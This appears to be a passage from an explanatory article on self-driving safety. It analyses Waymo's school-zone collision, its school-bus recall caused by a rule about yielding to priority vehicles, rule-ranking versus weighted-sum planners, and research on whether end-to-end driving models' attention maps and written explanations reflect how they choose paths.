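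NHTSA opened an investigation five days later. Its summary, the *ODI Resume* (2026), lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" in those surroundings, and how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones at drop-off and pick-up times.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) presents the collision as evidence of the system's value. The company wrote that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph, so the lower speed would be a large benefit.

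Waymo's post does not name the model or give its assumptions, but the figure is plausible. With both the car and the human braking at 7 metres per second squared, the difference could be explained if the human started braking about 0.3 seconds later.

The comparison's weakness is that it starts from the "same situation", which presumably means driving at 17 mph beside a queue of vehicles that could hide a child. Koopman said in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off earlier, or taken another route, and so would not have needed a panic stop. He also noted that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

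A rough calculation shows how much a small change in speed could matter. Over a fixed braking distance d, with constant deceleration a, the speed at impact follows from

v² = v₀² − 2ad

where v₀ is the speed when braking began. Waymo's figures make 2ad equal to 17² − 6², or 253 in units of mph squared. The same braking over the same distance gives these results.

| Speed when braking began | Speed at impact |
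|---|---|
| 25 mph | 19 mph |
| 20 mph | 12 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph |
| 16 mph | 2 mph |
| 15 mph | The car stops before contact |

The calculation ignores the girl's movement, which would probably have helped a slower car avoid her. She came from the car's left and had nearly crossed in front of it when it hit her, so driving 2 mph slower might have given her time to get clear, which supports Koopman. The table also partly supports Waymo, because the speed limit there was 25 mph and a driver going that fast would have hit her much harder.

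Slowing down would have caused little delay, since a car takes only about five seconds longer to cover 100 metres at 12 mph than at 17. If the planner had accounted for even a small probability of a hidden child, the severity of hitting one could easily have outweighed that delay.

It is unclear whether the car also broke a speed limit. It hit the girl about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph school zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that it was probably above that limit moments earlier. But gentle acceleration after the zone ended could explain the 17 mph, and the NTSB's preliminary account gives no earlier speeds. Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, including footage of what the girl was doing before she emerged. The video could also show how many of the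 warning signs were in the car's view.

### Adding penalties or ranking rules

When a planner adds penalties together, enough small conveniences can outweigh a serious risk. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), by Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy, proposes ranking the rules instead. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that measures how badly a path violates it, for example by counting the seconds above the speed limit. With a strict ranking, the planner compares two paths on the highest rule first and uses the next rule only if they tie. It might cross a double line to avoid a collision, but it would never risk a collision to save any amount of time.

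Censi and colleagues use four paths around an obstacle to show the effect of the ranking. In this simplified version, "yes" means the path violates the rule.

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Leaves the lane | Passes too close to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay behind the obstacle | Yes | No | Yes |
| B: squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes |
| C: go round | No | Yes | No |
| D: go round by a longer way | No | Yes | No |

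The highest rule is not being blocked, and the lowest is path length. The car takes path B if staying in the lane ranks above keeping clear of the obstacle, and path C if the engineers swap those two rules. Anyone can read the ranking and predict the result, which is much harder with a list of weights. The team suggested that regulators should ideally set such priorities after public debate.

Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) write in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* that weighted sums remain the most common method, but that the right weights vary greatly with the situation and are difficult to tune. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) gives an example involving a robot rather than a car. The robot had to avoid walls above all and, if possible, keep off a lawn. Only five of 20 combinations of weights avoided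 every wall collision. The best of those five did about as well as a strict ranking of the two goals.

The shape of a penalty matters as well as its size. Suppose that breaking a rule by an amount v makes the rest of the path better by bv. With a penalty of wv, the planner obeys the rule completely whenever w is greater than b. With a squared penalty, wv², the best choice is

v = b / 2w

which is never quite zero. With b = 10 and w = 1,000, the planner still breaks the rule by 0.005. A heavier weight shrinks the violation but does not remove it. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, prove a general version of this result.

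Ranking rules takes more computing time than adding them up in a weighted sum. A planner with L levels of rules has to solve L + 1 optimisation problems one after another at every step, while a weighted sum needs only one. With three levels and 100 steps a second, that means 400 problems a second instead of 100. Hajieghrary and colleagues at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics looked for weights that would make the weighted sum give the same answer as the ranking.

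Engineers often use steeply graded weights, such as 100 for safety, 10 for traffic law and 1 for comfort. In nine of the 11 types of scene that the team could calibrate, nearly equal weights matched the ranking instead. The penalty for breaking the lowest rule has to exceed what the car gains by breaking it, and a steep scale can make that penalty too small. In simulated driving, no single set of weights stayed valid for a whole drive, and a set typically lasted one step. The team therefore proposed a weighted sum with a monitor that switches to the full ranking when the weights stop working, but the monitor caught only some of the lapses.

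A strict ranking can also be too strict. If one path has a collision risk of 4 in 10 million and another has 5 in 10 million, the planner must take the safer one even if it adds an hour to the trip. Two estimated risks are almost never exactly equal, so the lower rules would hardly ever count. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, solves this by giving each rule an acceptable level of risk, γ. If a path's risk under that rule is q, the planner compares only the excess:

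e = max(q − γ, 0)

If γ is one in a million, both paths have an excess of zero, so the lower rules decide between them. But somebody must choose γ, which brings back some of the number-setting that ranking was meant to avoid.

Wongpiromsarn also lets each rule measure risk differently. Suppose a manoeuvre causes 100 units of harm once in every 100 attempts and none otherwise. Its average harm is 1, but the average over the worst 5% of attempts is 20. A rule about hidden children might use the worst-5% average, because an ordinary average can understate a rare disaster. This method has so far run on an artificial test problem and a simulated motorway merge.

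Engineers who write a rulebook also have to state uncomfortable choices explicitly. In one of the 2019 examples, a car that cannot avoid a crash must hit either an obstacle in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle. The rulebook puts avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault ahead of avoiding those that others cause, so the car hits the obstacle. That result seems reasonable, but the same ranking could lead the car to choose a crash that injures more people because it would not be at fault.

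Neither method can make up for a wrong score from perception. Censi and colleagues' example of a harm rule counts the kinetic energy that a crash transfers to human bodies, which is zero when an empty car hits a pole. A separate rule against hitting objects would protect the pole, unless it exempted objects with a low damage score. Engineers who rank rules must also decide whether keeping out of a school bus's way comes above or below waiting for its signals. A conflict between those two priorities was behind Waymo's school bus recall.

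## Why cars that had stopped for a school bus drove on

On 22 September 2025, a school bus in Atlanta stopped to let children off, with its red lamps flashing and its stop arm and crossing arm out. A driverless Waymo car approached the bus's right side from a side street and stopped, then drove round the front of the bus while children were getting off. According to NHTSA, the car steered briefly right to avoid the bus's front corner, then left to cross in front of it, then further left to drive along its entire left side. It passed the crossing arm, close to the children, and then the stop arm.

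NHTSA learned of the incident from the media, after a phone video spread online. The video begins partway through the manoeuvre and shows a slow turn but no full stop, according to The Autopian's *Waymo robotaxis under investigation for screwing up what should be the easiest*. The evidence that the car stopped first therefore comes from NHTSA's summary, which the agency wrote after contact with Waymo. NHTSA's later letter is less clear about whether the car stopped first, saying that it "failed to stop and remain stopped". Whether it did matters because Waymo's eventual explanation covers only cars that had begun to yield.

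Waymo first gave a different explanation. It said that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, that the lamps and stop sign were not visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Some of this is plausible, since a bus's signals are hard to see from a side street and its body hides the stop arm from anyone on its right. But the crossing arm was on the car's side of the bus, and the bus's front lamps faced the car once it pulled out in front.

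### Nineteen videos from Austin

Austin has much more complete evidence than Atlanta because its school district fitted stop-arm cameras to all its buses in 2016. The cameras recorded Waymo cars illegally passing buses 19 times between 19 August, the first day of the school year, and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Children appear in at least six of the videos.

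In the most alarming of these incidents, on South First Street on 14 November, a Waymo car stopped and a student crossed in front of it. The car then accelerated past the bus before the student had crossed the next lane and left the road. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo from the school district's lawyers, appears to describe the same incident, and adds that the car went on through a pedestrian crossing and a junction where all the other vehicles had stopped.

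Waymo said that in the Austin incidents its cars "proceeded cautiously when no individuals were in the path of the vehicle". That may be true of the incident on South First Street, since the student had already left the car's lane. But the path might not have stayed clear, because a student could turn back for a dropped bag or another could follow.

The video is consistent with two explanations of the car's behaviour there. The car may have stopped for the bus before something led it to leave, or it may have stopped only for the student, as it would for any pedestrian, and driven on when its lane was clear.

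| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of the Waymo software release that later led to the recall |
| Mid-September | The release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | The Atlanta incident |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 29 October | Austin's school district writes to Waymo about 12 violations |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee approves an urgent software change |
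| 5 November | Waymo starts installing the change and tells the district about "certain software updates" |
| 14 November | The South First Street incident |
| 17 November | Waymo finishes installing the change |
| 20 November | The district, now counting 19 violations, demands that Waymo stop driving at school bus hours |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

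Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo's letter of 5 November. The district took them as proof that the updates were not working, but they are weak evidence because Waymo was still installing the software and the cars involved may not have had it yet. They do show that the letter falsely reassured the district. On 24 November, in an NHTSA email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had stopped service during the hours the district wanted it to and whether it had an appropriate fix. Waymo kept driving during those hours.

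### Waymo's explanation

According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, a car correctly slowed or stopped for a school bus that had its red lamps flashing, its stop arm out, or both. While the car was yielding, its software calculated that it might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle. An existing feature for getting out of such vehicles' way then made the car set off again while the bus's signals were still on.

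The cars had detected the bus and stopped for it. If this account is right, they drove on because another goal came to outweigh the bus's signals, so better cameras would not have helped.

A driverless taxi that has stopped to pick someone up should move if a bus is stuck behind it. But when a school bus is loading, the law requires drivers to wait, even if that holds up someone else.

Waymo's phrase "or another priority vehicle" covers two different mistakes. The software might have wrongly predicted that the loading school bus was about to pull away and that the car was blocking it. Or a city bus might have been waiting behind the car, in which case the software would have been right that the car was holding up a priority vehicle, and wrong only to treat this as a reason to move. Better predictions would prevent the first mistake but not the second. Waymo did not disclose how often each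 happened.

### An old rule and a new way of predicting

Waymo says the feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles caused problems at school buses only after the August release changed the prediction method. The combination could have caused the problems even if neither part was faulty by itself.

| | Old prediction method | New prediction method |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the rule about priority vehicles** | The car waits | The car waits |
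| **With the rule about priority vehicles** | The car waits | The car may drive on |

Under the old method, the software presumably seldom classified a car waiting at a school bus as being in the way, so it rarely triggered the rule there. Engineers could have watched thousands of successful stops without learning that the rule was dangerous. Under the new method, the software did classify waiting cars this way, which triggered the rule.

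The new method may even have been more accurate overall. Suppose that engineers compare the two methods on a million predictions, of which 1,000 concern cars waiting at school buses. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Wrong predictions overall | Wrong predictions at school buses |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 20,000 | 10 |
| New method | 10,000 | 300 |

The new method halves the total number of errors but makes 30 times as many errors at school buses. An engineer who looked only at the overall error rate would approve it. To find the problem, the engineer would have to test the new predictions together with every rule that uses them, in the situations where each rule matters. Software with 50 features that can affect one another, for example, has 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs to check, not counting combinations of three.

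In *Written Testimony*, Peña (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer, told the US Senate that the company issues no software update without three layers of review. The leaders of 12 kinds of safety assessment judge the software against set criteria, a committee of senior managers combines their findings, and a board of three executives makes the final decision. If the same process was in place in August 2025, the faulty release passed all three layers.

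The school calendar may be part of the reason. The release is dated one day after Austin's school year began, so any car that tested it on public roads in the preceding weeks would have met few school buses loading children. Waymo has not offered this explanation, and it would not explain why the company's simulations, which can include a school bus at any time of year, failed to reveal the problem.

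Waymo's monitoring detected the problem within weeks. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October while studying why its cars were passing extended stop arms more often. By then the Atlanta video had circulated widely. The safety committee approved the urgent change a day after the Austin district's first letter, though the engineers had already been working on it.

### How a wrong prediction makes driving on look better

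Waymo has not published its planner's calculations, but a simple example shows how the fault could work. The planner chooses between waiting and proceeding by picking the option with the lower total penalty. Let q be the software's estimate of the probability that the car is impeding a priority vehicle. Impeding one carries a penalty of 40, and passing a school bus with its signals on carries a penalty of 20. Waiting adds a penalty of 1 for delay, and proceeding adds 1 for risk.

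cost of waiting = 40q + 1

cost of proceeding = 20 + 1 = 21

The car proceeds whenever q is above 50%. With the old prediction method q might be 5%, and with the new one 90%.

| Software | q | Cost of waiting | Cost of proceeding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the August release | 5% | 40 × 0.05 + 1 = 3 | 21 | Wait |
| After the August release | 90% | 40 × 0.9 + 1 = 37 | 21 | Proceed |
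| After the repair | 90% | 1 | 21 | Wait |

The penalty for passing the bus is the same in every row, so an engineer who checked only that number could not tell whether the car would wait or drive on.

The last row shows one way to implement the fix Waymo described. Waymo wrote that the updated software "does not prioritize moving to avoid impeding vehicles" over staying still for a school bus with its signals on. In the example, the planner drops the penalty for impeding while those signals are active, so q no longer affects the decision. In effect, this ranks the school bus rule above the rule against impeding traffic, which keeps the car stopped both when a city bus is waiting behind it and when its prediction about the school bus is wrong.

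Waymo could also have kept the penalty for impeding and raised the one for passing the bus, say from 20 to 60. The total penalty would then be 61 for proceeding and at most 41 for waiting, so the car would stay. But the car might still pass the bus if other penalties could grow. For example, if the penalty for delay rose by 1 for every five seconds of waiting, a car with q at 90% would drive on after a little over two minutes. A child who uses a wheelchair may need longer than that to board. A strict ranking keeps the car still however long the stop takes.

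The ranking applies only if the software has recognised that the bus's signals are on. If it registers them as off, the penalty for impeding applies again and the penalty for passing disappears, so waiting carries a total penalty of 37 and proceeding a total of 1.

The repair was specific to school buses, and Waymo did not say that it had corrected the predictions themselves. If it has not, the software could still wrongly treat the car as being in a priority vehicle's way elsewhere, such as at a crossing where a guard is holding back traffic. Waymo also mentioned "other enhancements" to its cars' behaviour around school buses but did not describe them.

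### What the lack of collisions proves

Waymo told NHTSA that none of these incidents had led to a collision, and that the sensors and software its cars use to avoid people kept working fully as the cars passed the buses. But it accepted that driving past a stopped school bus may carry a higher risk of collision than staying still.

The company has a point about its cars' other abilities. On South First Street, the car waited until the student was out of its lane. A self-driving car that passes a bus slowly, with sensors covering every direction, is probably less dangerous than a distracted driver who passes one at 30 mph.

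But working sensors can't detect a child on the far side of a bus, and the requirement to stop exists largely to protect that child. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars illegally passing school* also describes several videos in which Waymo cars, rather than creeping past buses, continued to accelerate past them while students were getting on and off.

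The number of incidents is also far too small for the lack of collisions to mean much. By mid-November, Austin had recorded 19 passes. Atlanta's schools had reported six since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). If each pass has the same probability p of a collision, the chance of 25 passes without one is

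(1 − p)²⁵

If p is 1%, which would be a terrible rate, this comes to 78%. It falls to 5% only when p reaches about 11%. So the record makes a risk above 11% per pass unlikely, but it is not enough to distinguish a risk of one in 100 from one in 100,000.

Human drivers also pass school buses illegally very often without hitting anyone. NHTSA attributed 61 deaths between 2000 and 2023 to vehicles illegally passing school buses, according to The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026). Austin's school district alone mailed more than 6,700 citations to drivers in the first few months of the 2025 school year. Even a bad driver could expect to make 25 illegal passes without a collision.

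Waymo cited the lack of harm, but it also accepted that its cars had to follow the rules of the road. *Waymo responds to safety concerns amid investigation into incidents caught on school* (McCarthy, 2025), an ABC News report, quotes Vishay Nihalani, a director of product management at the company, as saying that "just operating safely isn't enough".

### Incidents the explanation does not cover

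In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Philip Koopman argued that Waymo's explanation "simply does not match up with the videos". In many of them, he wrote, the car did not visibly stop or even slow down. In at least one, it stopped only when it was almost past the bus. Cars that did stop and start again generally weren't moving out of the bus's way. A school bus that is loading children doesn't move until it has closed its door and turned off its signals, so nothing is impeding it.

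Koopman's point about a loading bus is a good criticism of the software because it shows that the software's conclusion was absurd. But it does little to undermine Waymo's explanation, since software can reach absurd conclusions and Waymo says the software wrongly concluded that the car was in the way. Waymo's wording also allows for some other priority vehicle that really was waiting.

The positions of the cars are a better reason to doubt this explanation. A car in the oncoming lane is not in a bus's way unless the bus turns across it, and a car behind the bus can't hold it up. The Atlanta videos show a Waymo car crossing a double yellow line to get round a school bus at least three times. The software would have had to make a very strange prediction, such as the bus reversing, to conclude that a car behind the bus was impeding it. The explanation fits the 22 September incident in Atlanta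 better, at least once the car had pulled out, because the car was then directly in front of the bus.

Koopman's strongest objection concerns the cars that never slowed. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* reports that some cars in the Austin videos slowed or stopped before they went past, as Waymo's explanation requires. NewsNation's account, from the Austin station KXAN, also includes cars that did not stop, and cars that passed the first of a bus's two stop arms, halted abruptly beside the bus and then passed the second.

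| What the car did | Does Waymo's explanation fit? |
|---|---|
| Stopped, then went round the bus | Yes |
| Slowed without stopping, then carried on | Yes, because the recall also covers cars that were still "stopping" |
| Passed one stop arm, stopped beside the bus, then passed the other | Only for the second arm, because the car had already stopped too late |
| Drove past without slowing | No |
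| Passed a bus before the August release was in use | No |

A car that began to yield but almost immediately drove on might slow too little to notice on video, so a few of the apparent non-stops could belong in the second row. This explanation is much less plausible for a car that accelerated.

Waymo's own figures also suggest more than one cause. The company linked 12 citations to the defect, all dated between 25 September and 14 November. Austin had counted 19 violations by the end of that period. Even if all 12 citations came from Austin, seven of its violations would need another explanation, and more would if any of the citations came from Atlanta. Postal delays are unlikely to explain the gap, because the district sent Waymo a record of violations with its letter of 20 November, almost three weeks before the recall report.

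The dates suggest that the August release did not cause all the Austin violations. The city's school bus cameras began recording Waymo cars in the first week of school, but the release did not reach most of the fleet until mid-September. The district counted an average of 1.5 violations a week. If they were evenly spread, about eight happened before 25 September, close to the seven of the 19 that Waymo's figure leaves out. The cars would then have been passing buses about as often before the release was widespread as afterwards, so it could not have been the main cause. If most of the 19 came later, more than 12 happened while the release was in use, and some of those must have had another cause. Either way, the defect explains at most about two-thirds of the Austin cases.

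Some of the Atlanta cases may be even older, since the schools' count begins in May. In October, NHTSA judged that similar incidents had probably happened before 22 September, partly because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. But Waymo gave 22 September as the date of its first known event of this kind. Its report describes a car that slowed to 5 mph and then carried on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo did not name the city, so this may or may not be the Atlanta incident. If it is, Waymo and NHTSA disagree about whether the car stopped.

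The company said publicly that the defect "contributed to" the incidents, but never claimed that it explained all of them. Its engineers found the defect while investigating "increased rates" of passing, which implies that some cars were passing stopped buses before the rates went up. The recall report describes one defect and doesn't explain the other violations, so a reader could easily assume that the defect caused them all.

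A likely second cause is that the cars failed to recognise the buses' signals. Waymo worked with the Austin school district to record its buses' lights in different patterns and conditions, which suggests that the cars had not always recognised them correctly. Human mistakes can have the same effect. On 12 January 2026, according to the NTSB, a car that had stopped for a bus drove on after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer.

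Missy Cummings suspects a broader cause, a shift at Waymo towards end-to-end learning. She told The Verge that the incidents had "all the hallmarks of problems when you change architecture". Koopman speculated along similar lines. Such a shift could explain why cars that had once handled school buses well began to fail, and why some failed without slowing. But neither expert offered direct evidence that Waymo had made the change. The defect in the recall report is also evidence against it, because the defect involves a separate rule about priority vehicles and a separate method of prediction, and a pure end-to-end model might have neither.

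There are data that could show why the cars drove on. In December 2025 NHTSA asked Waymo to identify the causes of each incident and explain the decisions that led to it. When the agency opened its new inquiry eleven months later, it was still trying to determine the causes, according to Reuters.

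## What end-to-end driving models pay attention to

After a Waymo car hit a utility pole in Phoenix, the company traced the crash partly to a damage score that was too low. A network trained end to end may have no such score for an engineer to look up. Some objects still affect its path more than others, but their influence depends on millions or billions of internal numbers set during training.

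Training adjusts every stage of an end-to-end network, including image processing, to bring its planned path closer to the one the recorded driver took. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes how this probably works at Waymo. The network computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each object, and training determines what information the vector carries. In older systems, a programmer might have chosen to record a vehicle's type, speed and turn signal. A learned vector can include subtler things, such as the position of a pedestrian's head, but it can also lose details that rarely changed what recorded drivers did. A school bus's stop arm could be lost this way because it appears so rarely in the data.

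Training can also make a model rely too heavily on an input that isn't a hazard. Many models receive target points, positions on the planned route ahead of the car. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) explains that following these points is easier than interpreting the images, so a model may steer towards one even when it lies off the road. The research group therefore first trained its network to interpret images and added target points only in the last of three stages. In that stage, it withheld each of the three points 91% of the time, so about 75% of the examples (0.91³) had none.

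### What an attention weight measures

Most of these networks are transformers, which rely on an operation called attention. The network divides the camera images into patches and computes a key vector and a value vector for each. It also computes a query vector for whatever it is working out, such as a candidate path. It then combines them in three steps:

sᵢ = (q · kᵢ) / √d

aᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

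output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here q is the query, kᵢ is the key of patch i, and d is the number of entries in each vector. The score sᵢ is high when the query and key match well. The value vᵢ is the information the patch contributes, and the attention weight aᵢ is the patch's share of the output. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Developers often display them as a heat map over the image.

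A high weight does not show that an object affected the decision. In this invented example, the value is a single number for how strongly a patch favours braking.

| Patch | Score | Attention weight | Value | Contribution to braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the bus | 2 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Road | 1 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop arm | 0 | 0.09 | 5 | 0.45 |

A heat map would highlight the side of the bus, although nearly all the braking comes from the stop arm. The side of the bus reduces the braking because it takes weight away from the arm. Without that patch, the arm's weight would rise to 0.27 and the output would rise from 0.52 to 1.34.

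Real models are much harder to interpret because they repeat this operation in many layers, each with its own weights. After the first layer, a patch's vector already includes information from other patches, so a high weight on a patch of road may pass on information about the bus. A later layer may then discard that information.

Controlling which parts of an image a model can use is more informative than reading its weights. In *GGDriver*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a planner that starts with a coarse view of the whole scene and proposes 64 paths. For each path, it reads the image in fine detail only along a corridor three metres wide. The corridor covers, on average, about eight of the 64 blocks that the planner divides its camera images into. Detail from the corridor improved the planner's scores more than detail from the whole scene did, and the same amount of detail from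 random places made the scores worse.

This design suits hazards that the car might hit. A school bus in the opposite lane is outside the corridor, so the planner might have to detect its stop arm from the coarse view alone. However, the blocks are large, so some may include the bus anyway.

### Removing an object to see whether the path changes

A better test of whether an object matters is to remove it from the images and run the model again. If a car was slowing for a pedestrian, it should no longer slow once the pedestrian is gone. Researchers can measure the change as the average distance between the two planned paths:

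D = (‖w₁ − w₁′‖ + ‖w₂ − w₂′‖ + … + ‖w_H − w_H′‖) / H

The points w₁ to w_H are the car's planned positions at successive moments, and w₁′ to w_H′ are its planned positions after the edit.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested three models that write an explanation before planning a path: NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5, and AutoVLA. They took the object that a model gave as the reason for its manoeuvre, such as a stopped truck, and erased it from every frame. They also erased its shadows and reflections, because the red glow of a missing car's tail lights could still reveal that it had been there. For Alpamayo 1.5, the test covered 157 objects.

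After the edit, the models' explanations no longer included the missing object, so they did depend on the images. But the path did not always match the new explanation. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5's original plan was to "nudge right" around a stopped truck. With the truck removed, its explanation changed to nudging left because of another vehicle, but its path hardly changed. Manalu and colleagues give examples of such mismatches but don't report how often they occur.

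The test covers only objects that the model mentions. A model that overlooks stop arms would never give one as its reason, so the team would never remove one. To find such omissions, researchers would have to choose for themselves which hazards to add or remove.

### Learning from what people look at

Some researchers have tried to teach models what matters by recording where drivers look. In the Italian DR(eye)VE project, eight drivers wore eye-tracking glasses during 74 five-minute drives. A neural network learned to predict a map of the driver's gaze from video of the road. The predicted maps had a correlation of a little under 0.6 with the recorded ones, where 1 would be a perfect match.

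That result is less impressive than it sounds, because a single fixed map of the drivers' average gaze had a correlation of about 0.5. Drivers habitually look at the road far ahead, so a model can predict most of their gaze without recognising any hazard. On stretches where drivers looked somewhere unusual, the fixed map's correlation fell to about 0.2 and the network's to about 0.4. The network had learned something beyond the habit, but it was less accurate on these stretches, where the driver's attention was most informative.

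Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to reduce this problem in 2018 by concentrating on videos of moments when a driver had braked. They showed the videos to 45 people in a laboratory and combined the gaze of several viewers for each video. This captures more of the important objects, but people watching a screen don't have to steer and may look around more freely than drivers do.

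Gaze is also an incomplete record of what people notice. A driver can detect a school bus out of the corner of an eye, or look straight at it while thinking about something else. The dashcam experiments showed that people miss hazards more often when hazards are rare, and a model trained on their gaze could learn to miss the same hazards.

Other datasets ask people which objects matter instead of recording their eye movements. In DRAMA, which contains more than 17,000 driving scenes from Tokyo, people marked an object that might influence the car and described the risk. In Rank2Tell, several people graded the importance of objects in the same traffic scenes as high, medium or low. These labels are closer to what a planner needs, because a parked car and a child beside it can get different grades however long anyone looks at them, though the labels still depend on people recognising the hazard.

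For Waymo's research model EMMA, existing perception and prediction software chose the "critical objects" in the training examples, with no human labelling (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *EMMA*). This is cheaper and can label far more driving than people could, but any objects the older software misses are also missing from EMMA's training labels.

### Models that put their reasons into words

EMMA is based on Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, and takes in camera images and text. Before it gives a path, it describes the scene, lists the critical objects with their positions, describes what those objects are doing and states a driving decision, such as keeping its current low speed. Using Gemini could help in rare scenes because it was trained on text and images from across the internet, so it may have information about school buses that is missing from a fleet's recordings.

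Hwang and colleagues found that quality did not differ significantly whether EMMA wrote its reasons before or after the path. Reasons written after the path cannot have influenced it, so this result suggests that the written text had little influence on which path the model chose. Training on explanations may still have improved the model.

EMMA was a research model that could not use lidar or radar and needed a lot of computing power. Waymo later used Gemini to train the slower part of its current system, which interprets unusual scenes. Waymo says this part gives the rest of the system "hints" about situations far outside its standard training data, but is too slow for real-time control and lacks spatial awareness by itself. The software in the car is a smaller model that learned from a much larger one, so a demonstration of the larger model does not prove that the car can do the same.

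One of Waymo's examples is a police officer using hand signals at the site of a collision. Waymo published this example in August 2026. Three months later, it recalled its software because a car had stopped following an officer's directions once something blocked the car's view. Even if one component interprets gestures well, the car can still fail to follow them if the system doesn't retain the instruction.

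NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write a short "chain of causation" that links something in the scene to a driving decision. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), earlier training sets often gave vague reasons, such as wide roads or sunny weather, or referred to events that had not happened yet. NVIDIA claimed that the model planned up to 12% better on difficult cases than a version that produced only a path. In simulation, the model left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters.

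NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, released in August 2026, has 34 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). NVIDIA says handling rare events requires understanding cause and effect as well as detecting objects. The model can draw boxes on the image around the objects it mentions. In NVIDIA's own test, these boxes had an average overlap score of 0.71 with the correct ones, compared with 0.17 for a general-purpose model of similar size.

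The improvement in driving over Alpamayo 1.5 was much smaller. On 1,434 difficult recorded scenes, the new model's best of six planned paths was on average 0.911 metres from the real one, compared with 0.916 for Alpamayo 1.5. In NVIDIA's simulator, AlpaSim, the new model scored 1.50 and the old one 1.37, but their margins of error overlap.

NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduced Alpamayo 2 Edge in November, a 2-billion-parameter version small enough to run in a car. It takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn camera images into a path, during which a car at 30 mph travels a little over two metres. To save computing power, it writes out its reasons only when needed. It therefore has to recognise that a scene is unusual before it can reason about it, and it might never do so for a school bus that it mistakes for ordinary traffic.

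### Whether the stated reasons match the driving

A model's written explanation could be a rationalisation that has little to do with how the model chose its path, even if it sounds plausible. Manalu and colleagues tested this by editing the explanation before the model planned its path, while leaving the camera images unchanged. They either deleted the text or replaced its decision with a different one, such as nudging left instead of right. They also reworded the text without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect of this from the results. For comparison, they blanked out the images. The table gives the average change in the path in metres, including for a fourth model, ORION, which they tested on a different dataset.

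| Model | Text deleted | Decision changed | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

Changing the decision stated in the text affected ORION no more than harmless rewording did. Removing the text changed AutoVLA's path more than changing the text's meaning did. Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning, but a changed decision moved its path only about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. Some independence from the text is desirable, since a car should not swerve because of one wrong sentence, but it also makes the text a poor explanation of what the car did.

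The team also compared each model's unedited explanations with its paths. When Alpamayo 1.5's explanation included a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance. For Alpamayo-R1, it did so in 59 of 121. This measure may miss small manoeuvres, because a car that nudges right on a left-hand bend still ends up further left.

AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 66 of 74 scenes on the same dataset, even though changing its stated decision had a fairly small effect. The text and the path may have agreed because both followed from the same images and driving instruction, so their agreement is weak evidence that the stated reasons caused the action.

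A model can learn to drive better without giving better reasons for its driving. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of an Alpamayo model on 200 scenes in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, one from before and one from after training that rewarded good results. The later version often planned more accurate paths even where an annotator judged that its explanation had not improved or had got worse.

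The team, which included an NVIDIA researcher, then trained a model by rewarding explanations that matched the scene and followed logically from step to step. On artificially altered images of rare situations, it responded 1.6 times as well as an existing leading model. This is encouraging, but the researchers acknowledge that a model can write consistent reasons and still compute its path in some other way. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes checking for mismatches while the car is driving. This could catch an explanation that contradicts the path, but not one that fits the path without having influenced it.

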